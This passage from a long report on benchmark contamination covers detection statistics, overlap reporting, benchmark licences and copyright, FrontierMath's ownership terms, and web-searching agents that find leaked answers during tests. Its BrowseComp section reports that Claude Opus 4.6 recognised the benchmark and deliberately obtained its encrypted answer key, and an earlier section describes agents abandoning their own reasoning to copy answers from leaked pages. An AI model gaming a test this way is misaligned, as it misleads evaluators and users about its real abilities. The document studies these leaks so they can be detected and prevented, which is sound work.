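Oren and colleagues avoid this by cutting the test into blocks of neighbouring questions, for example 50 blocks of 20. For each block, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions. For a clean model, these differences average about zero, and a standard statistical test (a t-test) measures how unlikely the observed average would be if the model were clean. Small but consistent differences across 50 blocks can add up to very strong evidence of contamination.

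To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia text, and added ten test sets to the data. The block version detected all seven test sets that appeared ten or more times, and the weakest result had a *p* of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. It missed all three that appeared only once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

They then applied it to four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks. Nearly all the results were consistent with clean models. The clearest exception was Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where *p* was 0.001. The lowest value among about 30 tests of clean models would typically be around 0.03, so 0.001 looks suspicious, but Oren and colleagues treat it as borderline.

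The test only works if the published order of the questions is arbitrary. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them, including GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The questions in those files presumably follow some pattern that a clean model can pick up. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publishing and to state that they did.

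The test also needs the model's word probabilities, which the maker of a commercial model may not disclose. It detects only training on the file itself, in its published order. If a developer trained on rephrased questions, or on pages that each quote one question, the model would have no order to remember. A developer who wanted to cheat could shuffle the file before training. A significant result is strong evidence of a leak, but an insignificant one is much weaker evidence that there was none.

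Newer detectors use other signals but have similar weaknesses. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, put some of a benchmark's questions in the prompt before asking another. The added questions usually make a model more confident if it has never trained on the benchmark, but can make it less confident if it has, because they disrupt what it memorised. Other researchers look for traces of familiar questions in a model's internal activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a published detector that scored 54.0 for items seen once and 51.9 for items seen twice, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

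*Excess Separability* also suggests that test authors publish a random half of their questions, say 1,000 of 2,000, and keep the other half secret as a "matched twin". Because the split is random, a model that did not train on leaked questions should score about the same on both halves. If it scores 80% on the published half and 62% on the secret half, the gap measures the effect of publication. The popular benchmarks MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and MATH came without a twin, and adding one now would mean writing new questions and debating whether they are equally hard.

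### Reporting the overlap

The developer has the training data, so it doesn't need these indirect methods. Zhang and colleagues propose that whenever a developer reports a score on a public test, it should either release its training data or publish how much of the test appears in that data. They compare this to statisticians publishing confidence intervals with their estimates. Each developer would choose which tests to report and how to measure the overlap, as long as it explained its method.

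*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes one such measurement, in which software takes 50-character stretches of a test question, one starting at each word, and counts how many occur anywhere in the training data. A question is "clean" if fewer than 20% do, "dirty" if at least 80% do and "suspicious" in between. For example, a question with 43 of its 50 stretches in the training data is dirty, because the share is 86%.

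These figures may include matches on stock phrases. Questions from the American law school entrance test often ask what "could be a complete and accurate list of the" items in a puzzle, and a filter that matches eight words in a row would flag any page containing that phrase. Other overlaps may involve only the source material for the questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer the neutral word "overlap" to "contamination", and say that overlap isn't always a fault.

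A published analysis doesn't settle whether a model's training data was contaminated. OpenAI reported a strong result for GPT-4 on programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. An outsider then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones tried. The sample was only about twenty problems, but a gap that large is hard to explain by luck or difficulty. Zhang and colleagues still count GPT-4 among the nine models with adequate reporting, because they did not judge how good each method was.

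Full reporting still appears to be rare. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 disclosure requirements, up to August 2026. No release met the requirement on train-test overlap, not even the 14 open-source releases, whose developers had published training code and substantial information about the data.

This does not mean that reporting collapsed after Zhang and colleagues' survey, because Islam and Zaman used different criteria. Zhang and colleagues gave full credit to any developer that released its training data, since outsiders could then measure the overlap. Islam and Zaman required a statement of overlap covering all the relevant evaluations and gave no credit for figures on a few selected benchmarks. They also looked only at pretraining. A developer that did what the K2-Horizon team did for 18 benchmarks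 would probably still score zero under their criteria.

In late 2025, Anthropic described at length how it filtered training data for Opus 4.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results on dozens of benchmarks, but the table of contents lists no section on decontamination. Anthropic may still filter its data in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tried to get developers to agree on a common protocol with the same benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had no incentive to join. A developer that publishes an overlap of 8% looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's overlap is 30%.

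Angulo and colleagues try to reduce that burden with a short form that accompanies each score and accepts "unknown" as a valid answer. It has fields for contamination controls, the effort spent on getting the model to perform its best, the kinds of test item, and whether the tester also tried freshly generated versions of the questions. Each form covers one score rather than the whole benchmark, because a model may find the answers in one run and not in another. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, none of which addressed all five types of contamination that the group distinguishes. The coders often disagreed on the details, so the finding is more reliable as a general picture than as a measurement.

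### Official guidance

Governments have issued little guidance on contamination. The EU's code of practice goes furthest, even though it mentions canary strings only as an example.

Angulo and colleagues credit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, with describing "solution contamination" in 2025. This happens when an AI agent finds the answer inside the test environment, for instance when a software project's saved history already contains the fix the agent is supposed to write. The center distinguishes this from tricking the software that marks the answers. Neither a canary string nor a clean training set would prevent solution contamination.

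In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google was testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The tests run inside a secure computing environment, where Google cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs were already meant to keep questions used in testing out of training data, but evaluators had to trust that developers would honor them. The experiment replaces that trust with a technical guarantee. It protects only unpublished questions, so it does nothing for MMLU or BIG-bench, which are already public.

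### Whose duty?

Only the publisher of a test can mark it before it spreads, and marking takes almost no effort. The publisher can also shuffle the questions and keep a matched second set, or forbid training in the licence. Anthropic suggests that people who use a test add the string when they post a model's answers, since such answers were among the material that got past Anthropic's filters. Dataset makers are well placed to filter too, because filtering once would spare every later user the same work.

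Unlike these people, the developer can find out what is in its training data, and it usually also chooses which scores to advertise. A developer that searches only for marked files will still train on any unmarked tests in its data, including nearly all those written before 2022 and any copies with the string removed. The developer should therefore be mainly responsible for checking, and the K2-Horizon team's search for 208 benchmarks suggests that this is practical.

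Developers cannot know about every test, and may not learn of a small research group's benchmark until after training. If they filter on the canary string, they can still exclude tests that carry it. A fair division of responsibility would have developers search their training data for questions from every test whose scores they publish, and remove any document with a recognised string, whether or not they know the test. If an obscure test has no string, its author has less reason to complain when its questions end up in training.

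Under EU copyright law, a publisher that fails to opt out of mining bears the consequences itself. A test author who forgets the canary string loses very little, but the omission can harm people who rely on the inflated score and had no say in whether the file was marked. An unmarked test may be free to copy, depending on its licence, but a developer that trained on it still owes those people an honest account of its score.

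## Benchmark licences and the FrontierMath agreement

A test's author can also try to control training through the licence, but most benchmark licences leave training out. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, ran a modified language model on eleven tests and recorded the licence that came with each. Nine are easy to classify:

| Stated licence | Tests | Main condition |
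|---|---|---|
| MIT | MMLU, GSM8K, InjecAgent | Keep the copyright notice |
| Apache 2.0 | IFEval, Glaive FC, IH-Challenge | Keep the notices and mark changes |
| BSD 2-Clause | TensorTrust | Keep the copyright notice |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | Credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms |
| None stated | SysBench | No permission given |

The other two mix material from several sources. One, Long-IFEval, pads its prompts with essays, mostly by the investor Paul Graham, and Li found no public licence for them.

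MMLU's MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the questions, so a developer that trains on all of them does not break the licence. The one difficulty is that copies must include the copyright and permission notice, and a model that reproduces the questions will not reproduce the notice with them.

Li warns that "not stated" does not mean unrestricted. Under copyright law, a copier without a licence has no permission and must rely on an exception such as fair use. SysBench therefore has the strictest legal terms in the table, though its authors may have forgotten to add a licence.

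Li's training data included 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose Creative Commons licence bars commercial use. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, put a similar restriction on their model weights and note that the licences of their training sources vary.

Their paper also shows how developers usually separate training from testing. Many benchmarks have separate parts for training and testing. About a quarter of the initial training data for Zhuang and colleagues' largest model came from the training and development parts of 15 benchmarks. They removed items that matched the test parts to keep their scores valid. An MIT licence on the whole benchmark would have let them train on both parts.

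### Would a ban on training bind a developer?

An author could add a ban on training to a benchmark's licence, but a copyright licence only gives permission, so a developer that needs no permission can ignore its conditions. If training is fair use, as Judges Alsup and Chhabria found for books, the ban adds nothing to the author's copyright claim. The terms of Creative Commons licences expressly do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, so a non-commercial condition restricts a company only if its copying would otherwise infringe.

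A contract is different because the developer makes a promise, for instance by clicking "I agree" before downloading the file. Fair use is not a defence to breach of contract, but US courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides promises not to copy. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, enforced the terms of a telephone directory on CD-ROM against a buyer who resold its listings online, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, in New York, held that copyright law displaced a lyrics site's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying lyrics. Under these rulings, a benchmark author suing for breach of contract would have a better chance in Chicago than in New York.

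Even an enforceable contract binds only those who accepted it. If a student downloads the test, agrees to the terms and posts the questions on a forum, a developer that crawls the forum is not bound by those terms, even if the copy includes a canary string. The author of a free test would also struggle to show a financial loss.

In the EU, a machine-readable ban on training could count as an opt-out from text and data mining, which has legal force even if a company has not agreed to it. But the copyright directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the separate exception for scientific research, so a university with lawful access could still mine the benchmark for research.

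### The MATH takedown

A licence can cover only the rights that the person granting it holds. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) released 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions under the MIT licence, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They relied on fair use for the problems and accepted responsibility for any violation of rights. They quoted two of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

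In January 2025 Art of Problem Solving (2025), a US company that teaches competition mathematics, sent Hugging Face a copyright notice about the MATH dataset. The company had compared MATH with Alcumus, its online practice system, and found that more than 10,000 of MATH's 12,500 problems scored at least 95 for similarity. It suspected that many of the others came from older versions of its problems.

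Two of its examples show how divided the rights can be. In 2019, a company employee wrote both the question and the solution for a problem about the dot product of two vectors. Another problem, about a repair crew laying planks to reach the centre of a circular fountain, came from a 2005 contest run by MATHCOUNTS, a school competition. The company used that question with permission and wrote its own solution, so a researcher who wanted to use the fountain problem might have needed to ask both organisations.

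The company's copyright claim is probably weakest on the shortest items, because copyright does not protect mathematical facts and there are only a few ways to explain in two lines why the answer is −12. The claim is much stronger against someone who copies thousands of solutions together.

Hugging Face had disabled the MATH dataset by 16 January 2025, according to Inspect Evals' *MATH*, which documents a version of the test in a collection published by the UK government. The dataset's Hugging Face page now shows the notice *Access to this dataset has been disabled* and records no downloads in the past month. The maintainers of the Inspect Evals version switched to another copy, MATH-lighteval, and were still updating the test in May 2026. Art of Problem Solving had also asked Hugging Face to remove datasets derived from MATH, including any that did not mention it by name. Neither company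 could remove the solutions from models already trained on them.

The takedown does not establish that Hendrycks and colleagues infringed. The DMCA protects a host from liability for its users' uploads if, among other things, it removes material promptly after a valid notice, so Hugging Face had a strong reason to comply without deciding whether the copying was fair use. If the company that sent the notice is right about its solutions, the MIT licence never gave anyone permission to use them, and a developer that trained on MATH needs its own defence.

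### Copying a work only to test a model

Art of Problem Solving objected to a public file that anyone could download, including a student looking for free practice problems. An evaluator who keeps the file private and tests a model on it does not give the public access to the problems. No court has decided whether copying protected material only to test a model is fair use, or whether the EU's text and data mining exception covers it.

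*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) argues for fair use in unusual detail. The benchmark adapts 522 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Competition, a university mathematics contest whose problems belong to the Mathematical Association of America. Its creators give four reasons: they use the problems only for academic research, testing a model serves a different purpose from running a contest, they changed the problems and solutions, and the benchmark does not affect demand for the contest or its problems, which are already free online.

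The second and fourth reasons are the best, because they concern the two factors that have mattered most in the AI cases. The first would not help a company that tests a product before selling it. The third could count against the benchmark's creators, since changing a work does not by itself give the copy a new purpose, and the right to adapt a work belongs to its owner.

But adapting the questions is also a good way to detect contamination. For 100 problems, the creators made versions with different constants and variable names. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 51 of the originals but an average of 43 of the altered versions, which suggests it remembered some of the originals. A test author who is allowed to copy questions but not change them could not do this check.

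The closest US precedent for private testing is *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009). The company behind Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, kept copies of students' essays to compare with later submissions. The Fourth Circuit held that this was fair use because the company used the essays for comparison and did not offer them for people to read. An evaluator likewise uses a passage from the taxi story to produce a score. If only the score leaves the evaluator's computer, the test gives nobody a substitute for reading the story in the Times.

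Publishing the questions is harder to defend. In *Chicago Board of Education v. Substance* (2003), a teacher who edited a newspaper printed the city's secret exams in it to criticise them. The Seventh Circuit rejected his fair use defence, partly because the board could not reuse the questions once they were public. The same reasoning would help the owner of a secret test against a developer that trained on it, since training can destroy the test's value even if no questions are published. It would not help in a claim over MMLU, which made its questions freely available.

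Exam boards might reply that there is a market for testing uses too, because AI companies could pay for questions. That argument is circular in the way that troubled judges in the training cases, but it would be stronger if such sales became common.

Under EU law, a court could reasonably go either way on whether testing a model counts as text and data mining. An evaluator runs software over a text to generate information, which seems to fit the definition, but the information is about the model rather than the text. Advocate General Szpunar did not address the point in the Google case. Copies that exist only for moments in a model's input might instead qualify under the separate exception for temporary copies. The mining exception permits copying but not publication, so it would not have covered the public MATH file.

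### Copyleft code and bought code in SWE-Bench Pro

The answers to coding tests are often public before the tests exist. A typical task asks a model to fix a bug in a real project, and the project's later history contains the fix its programmers accepted. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to use licences to keep that history out of training data. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers.

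Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects under copyleft licences | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other projects of the same kind | Kept private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scores published, code kept private |

A copyleft licence such as the GPL lets anyone copy, run and change the code, but anyone who distributes a program based on it must release the source code on the same terms. It does not forbid training, but Deng and colleagues expect developers to avoid GPL code because a court might treat a model, or the code it writes, as based on the GPL code.

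A later abstract of *SWE-Bench Pro* goes further, saying that these licences "legally restrict" use in commercial training. That is an overstatement, because the licence's conditions do not apply if training is fair use. Scale Labs more accurately calls the choice a "legal deterrent". It deters only developers that sort their code by licence and worry about the GPL. Outsiders cannot tell from a GPL file in a project whether anyone trained on that project.

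Private code offers better protection because crawlers cannot reach it. Scale AI bought some of the codebases and got others by acquiring companies, so it also has the owners' consent. But each time Scale AI tests a model on another company's servers, it loses control of the code and depends on that company's promises about logs.

Scores alone cannot show whether the deterrent worked. In the 2025 paper, the best score was 23.3% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best public score reached 80.3% within eight months. Better models or leaked answers could explain the rise. The gap between the two sets doesn't show whether answers leaked either, since Deng and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of commercial code.

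OpenAI had encouraged developers to adopt SWE-Bench Pro after finding contamination and design faults in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It has withdrawn that advice because its audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken. Many had tests that enforced details missing from the task description. OpenAI did not blame contamination, but such faults increase the advantage a model gains from it, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the missing details, while a correct solution written without them may fail.

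The held-out set would give a fairer comparison than the commercial one because its projects resemble the public ones. If a model scored 70% on the public set and 50% on the held-out set, the most likely reason for the gap would be training on the published tasks. Similar scores would not rule out training on the answers. The held-out tasks are secret, but they come from open-source projects, so a developer could have trained on the answers to both sets without seeing the benchmark.

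### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is unusual because an AI developer, OpenAI, owns the problems that form the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned these 300 problems, which Epoch, a research group that measures AI progress, collected from mathematicians. OpenAI has both the questions and the solutions, except for a 50-problem held-out set for which it was to receive only the questions.

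Our World in Data counts 350 problems in FrontierMath, including 50 very difficult ones, and only 12 are public. Epoch may test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. These terms keep the problems off the web and so out of ordinary crawls. They also give OpenAI, whose own models are tested on the benchmark, much more access to the problems than its competitors have.

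OpenAI owns the FrontierMath materials, so copyright and licences can't restrain how it uses them. Only a promise could. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that the materials would not be used in training. One reply told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. Epoch's fuller clarification covers ownership, access and disclosure but does not mention the agreement.

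A spoken agreement can be binding, but if the parties later disagree about its terms, a court has only their recollections. The FrontierMath agreement also seems too narrow to ensure a fair test. OpenAI could keep its promise not to train on the problems and still use them as validation data, releasing whichever version of a model scored best on them. An OpenAI researcher went beyond the agreement and denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders could not check the promise or the denial.

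The held-out set provides evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's word. Epoch can compare a model's score on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its score on the other 50. But 50 problems give an imprecise answer. For a model with a true success rate *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* problems is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points for the 50 held-out problems and 3 points for the other 250. The standard error of the difference is nearly 8 points, so a gap smaller than about 15 points could easily be luck. A model that had memorised a share *m* of the 250 problems would gain *m*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its success rate without memorisation. At *p* = 50%, it would have to memorise 30% of the problems to gain 15 points, so this comparison would probably miss a leak that affected 25 problems (10%).

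The comparison also assumes that the 50 held-out questions are as hard as the rest, which Epoch can best ensure by choosing them at random. Because OpenAI receives the held-out questions, it could work out the solutions with its own staff or models. Results on a held-out set that the developer had never seen would be stronger evidence.

Epoch says that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know an AI company was paying, although its contract with OpenAI did not stop it from telling them. Epoch did need OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3, but even then it did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions.

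Contributors may well have validly sold their work, so the main question is whether they knew enough to make the choice they would have wanted. Some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, asked for more money, or insisted on a written ban on training. Epoch wrote to them afterwards and promised to disclose funding and access before people take part in future projects. That is the right remedy for new contributors, but it comes too late for the original ones. Epoch's decision to take the money is understandable, since hundreds of expert problems are expensive and it had approached several other funders first.

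### A public ranking as a source of training data

One developer got access to FrontierMath by contract. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, developers get test material by taking part. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. If a company runs its own model, each prompt sent to that model passes through the company's servers. At the time of the main study of these data flows, the site's terms also let its operators publish visitors' conversations under a Creative Commons licence.

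That study is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, whose models appear in the ranking. They examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. The site showed some companies' models to visitors more often, and it let some companies test many unreleased versions, including 27 that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Each additional version gave the company more prompts and another chance at a high score.

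To measure how much the data helped, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on three mixtures that contained 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts drawn from the site, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, fell slightly, so the gains on the kind of prompt that Arena's visitors write did not carry over to exam questions.

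The site's operators objected to the study because a language model judges ArenaHard, whereas people vote on the site. That is a good reason not to read the 112% as a gain in the public ranking, but the experiment still shows that the prompts are useful training data. The estimates of each company's share do not depend on the experiment.

Singh and colleagues' case does not depend on finding copied test questions. Arena's visitors keep writing new prompts, so a company cannot memorise future ones, but it can learn what visitors tend to ask and which answers they prefer. Searching its training data for exact matches would reveal little of that. The visitors can hardly be said to have chosen this use, since most came to try out a chatbot and had little reason to think about which company would train on what they wrote.

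## Tests in which the model can search the web

Canary strings and licences are meant to keep test questions out of training data. They don't stop a system that can search the web during the test from finding a page with the answers.

Many AI products, called deep research agents, now search the web repeatedly before they answer. The model writes a query, opens some of the results, writes another query, and may repeat this hundreds of times. Evaluators often test these agents on exams written for models without web access. Researchers publish these exams for others to use, so the answers are online and an agent can find them during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, and it can affect a model that never trained on the test.

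### From the query to the score

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research on the 1,273 questions of MedQA, which come from US medical licensing exams. The agent was built by Alibaba, where some of the researchers work. On one question, it began to reason about the case, then searched for more evidence and found a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that contained the same question with its correct answer. The agent dropped its own reasoning and gave the answer from the page, and the scoring software marked it correct.

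Pages like this sometimes list the options in a different order, so the agent may copy the wrong letter and correct itself a turn or two later.

As with a leak in training, a leaked answer raises the score only if the agent would otherwise have got the question wrong. Wang and colleagues' software found web pages containing both the question and the answer for 34 MedQA questions, or 2.7%. The agent scored 89% without search, so it would probably have got about 30 of the 34 right anyway. The leak then adds about four correct answers, or 0.3 points. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, the software found answers for 507 of 2,089 questions. The agent scored 72% without search, so by the same calculation the leak adds nearly 7 points, just under half of the agent's gain from searching. Both estimates assume that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest.

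Wang and colleagues report a maximum score inflation of 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test written by experts. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions whose search results contained no suspicious web addresses, 20.8%. It is probably too high, because the answer itself turned up for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points unless the software missed several leaks. On MedMCQA, the agent scored lower overall (87.3%) than on the questions without suspicious addresses (90.2%), possibly because agents search longer on hard questions and so come across more copies of the test.

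### Blocking the leaked pages

Han and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, got around this difficulty by running the same questions with and without the leaked pages. They tested three Perplexity systems in May and June 2025 and searched the logs for copies of the tests on Hugging Face:

| Benchmark | Questions | Share that met a leaked copy |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 expert questions | About 3.4% |
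| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, run four times | 1.9–4.2% |

On HLE, two of the systems scored higher on the affected questions than on the others, one by more than 10 points and the other by more than 20. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again, accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which suggests that the gap was not only due to those questions being easier.

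If that means percentage points, it comes to about 13 of the 84 HLE questions on which Sonar Pro, one of the systems, encountered a leak, or half a point on the whole test. That can matter, because OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE.

The true effect may be larger, because the check caught only Hugging Face copies with the test's name in their URL. Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages published before each benchmark. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. No question should have needed later information, so some of the excluded pages were probably copies or discussions of the tests. GPQA scores barely changed in any of these experiments, even with search off.

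In 2025 the search tools of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models almost never returned a Hugging Face page. Wang and colleagues later found that Gemini Deep Research had opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Yet Gemini scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly. A leak rate is therefore a poor measure of how inaccurate a score is. Another agent, Valyu, opened no leaked pages for those 100 questions, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Valyu's leak rate was 78%.

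### BrowseComp

Evaluators cannot turn search off when they want to measure how well a model searches. OpenAI built BrowseComp in 2025 to measure this. Its 1,266 questions may require an agent to go through tens or even hundreds of websites, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025). According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote questions that were hard to solve but had short, easily checked answers, and confirmed that ChatGPT could not solve them, even with browsing.

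Short answers are easy to grade, but they make a leak more damaging because a single line on a web page can reveal them. OpenAI released BrowseComp with a canary string and guidance on leaks, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a page that ranks agents and quotes only the examples OpenAI made public. The answer key was encrypted, but Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and deliberately obtained answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

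In its February 2026 system card for that model, Anthropic reported a BrowseComp score of 86.81% for a version in which one copy of the model delegates searches to others. A month later it corrected the score because an improved detector had flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran those 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, so the score fell by three questions, to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have given 85.94%.

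For the version with a single copy of the model, Anthropic took the harsher approach of marking three flagged answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Both corrections are small, and publishing them was good practice. But the first detector had missed these cases, and outsiders can't tell how many the second one missed.

Other agents have lost more. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, audited five openly available agents on BrowseComp. They counted a run as leaked if the agent went looking for benchmark material and the page it got back closely matched the question:

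| Agent | Leaked runs | Score | Score with leaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

On its leaked runs, Agents-A1 scored 91.6% before the block and 46.5% after it. That 45-point drop, on 11.2% of the questions, accounts for the 5-point fall in its total. The fall also puts Agents-A1 behind Pang and colleagues' own agent, which scored 61.6%. They therefore had an interest in the result, but their calculation is easy to follow.

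Blocking pages does not remove answers already stored in a model's weights. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without web access. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Some of these answers may come from contaminated training data and some from broad general knowledge. In either case, the model can start from a likely answer and use the web only to confirm it, which is much easier than the search BrowseComp was meant to measure.

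LiveBrowseComp, a newer test, tries to avoid this by regularly replacing its questions with ones about recent events. GPT-5.2 scores 65.8% on BrowseComp but 28.0% on LiveBrowseComp. Memory may explain only part of that gap, because the two tests use different questions. Replacing the questions also means that someone has to keep writing and checking new ones, and that scores from different months come from different versions of the test.

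### What each party could do, and the cost

Benchmark publishers can hide the answers. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark that runs on its own test websites, stores the correct values in an encoded form and returns plausible wrong codes to agents that make common mistakes. An agent could decode the values without a key, so the encoding mainly prevents it from finding an answer by accident. Encryption is stronger, but everyone who runs the test still has to be able to read the answers.

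A publisher can also require users to register before they download the test. HLE and GPQA both do this on Hugging Face, but the leaked copies that Han and colleagues found came from third parties who had re-uploaded the tests without this requirement. Wang and colleagues want data-use agreements to forbid such redistribution. Like the benchmark licences discussed earlier, these agreements would bind only the people who accepted them. Withholding the answers works best, but then outsiders cannot score their own models or find mistakes in the answer key.

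Evaluators can block pages. For HLE, Anthropic published a blocklist of 27 URL patterns, which covers all of Hugging Face, several homework sites, the paper that introduced HLE, a Hacker News discussion and a post on X. Anthropic then had another Claude model review every transcript. Staff checked the transcripts it flagged and marked the answers wrong in confirmed cases.

A blocklist needs constant updating and can remove pages that an agent could legitimately use. Two companies that block different pages also give their models slightly different tests, which makes their results harder to compare. Wang and colleagues would go further and run every agent on the same closed collection of documents. That would make comparisons fairer but reveal less about how an agent performs on the open web.

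Search logs let other people check the result. Without them, an auditor can usually establish only that a leak was possible. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) rates each route to the answers as open, partial, closed or unknown, and does not treat an open route as proof that an agent used it. Commercial agents typically show a summary and some links, which is too little to establish whether the agent used such a route.

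Test logs contain the questions and often the answers. Han and colleagues warn that publishing them spreads the test further, although they released their own in full so that others could audit the work. Pang and colleagues found that the published logs of earlier agents had become one source of leaked answers. Readers can even use a published blocklist to find leaked material. A reasonable compromise is to publish the addresses each agent opened and the number of flagged runs, and to give the full text only to auditors who agree not to pass it on.

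### Should retrieval honour a canary string?

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends putting canaries in every source that an agent may read during a test. A canary is a hidden random value that an honest solver has no reason to see, so if one appears in an agent's output, the evaluator knows not to trust the score. This does not inconvenience ordinary users, because it removes no pages from their search results.

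Asking search providers to skip every page that carries a canary string is a much bigger request. It would let evaluators rely less on blocklists and would protect small benchmarks that no blocklist includes. It would also keep pages from people who have good reason to read them. A teacher might ask a chatbot what kind of arithmetic BIG-bench tests, or a programmer might need help loading one of its files. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* notes that the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, which are written for people to read. Pang and colleagues accept that reading benchmark material may be fine in everyday use, when the model isn't being tested.

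Anyone can paste the string into an ordinary page, which would do more harm in search than in training. If a company put it on a page about a product recall, chatbots would stop finding the page for users who need it immediately. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of chatbots' answers can state that preference directly, for instance with the IETF draft's `ai-use=n`, and doesn't need to use a marker meant for tests.

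Honouring the string also would not have stopped many of the leaks that Han and colleagues found, because many of the Hugging Face copies lacked it. Third parties had removed it from some copies of HLE and GPQA.

Search providers should let evaluators turn on a filter that blocks pages marked with a fixed string, and leave it off for everyone else. Perplexity already let Han and colleagues exclude websites and set date limits. They could not run the same experiments on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents, whose public interfaces offered fewer filters. Outside evaluators can't install a blocklist inside a company's product, so only the company can provide the filter. It should be easy to provide, since the software only has to look for the string in pages it has already fetched.

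If the provider later trains on its users' conversations, the string should again keep the marked material out of training. When a chatbot reads a marked page to help the teacher, the questions may stay in the conversation log, possibly without the string. The provider would need to record that the page was marked when the chatbot fetched it, and then leave that conversation out of the training data.

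## Medical records and chat logs: consent for each use

Medical records and chatbot conversations contain information that people gave for a particular purpose, so each later use raises the question of what they agreed to.

### Testing a model on hospital records

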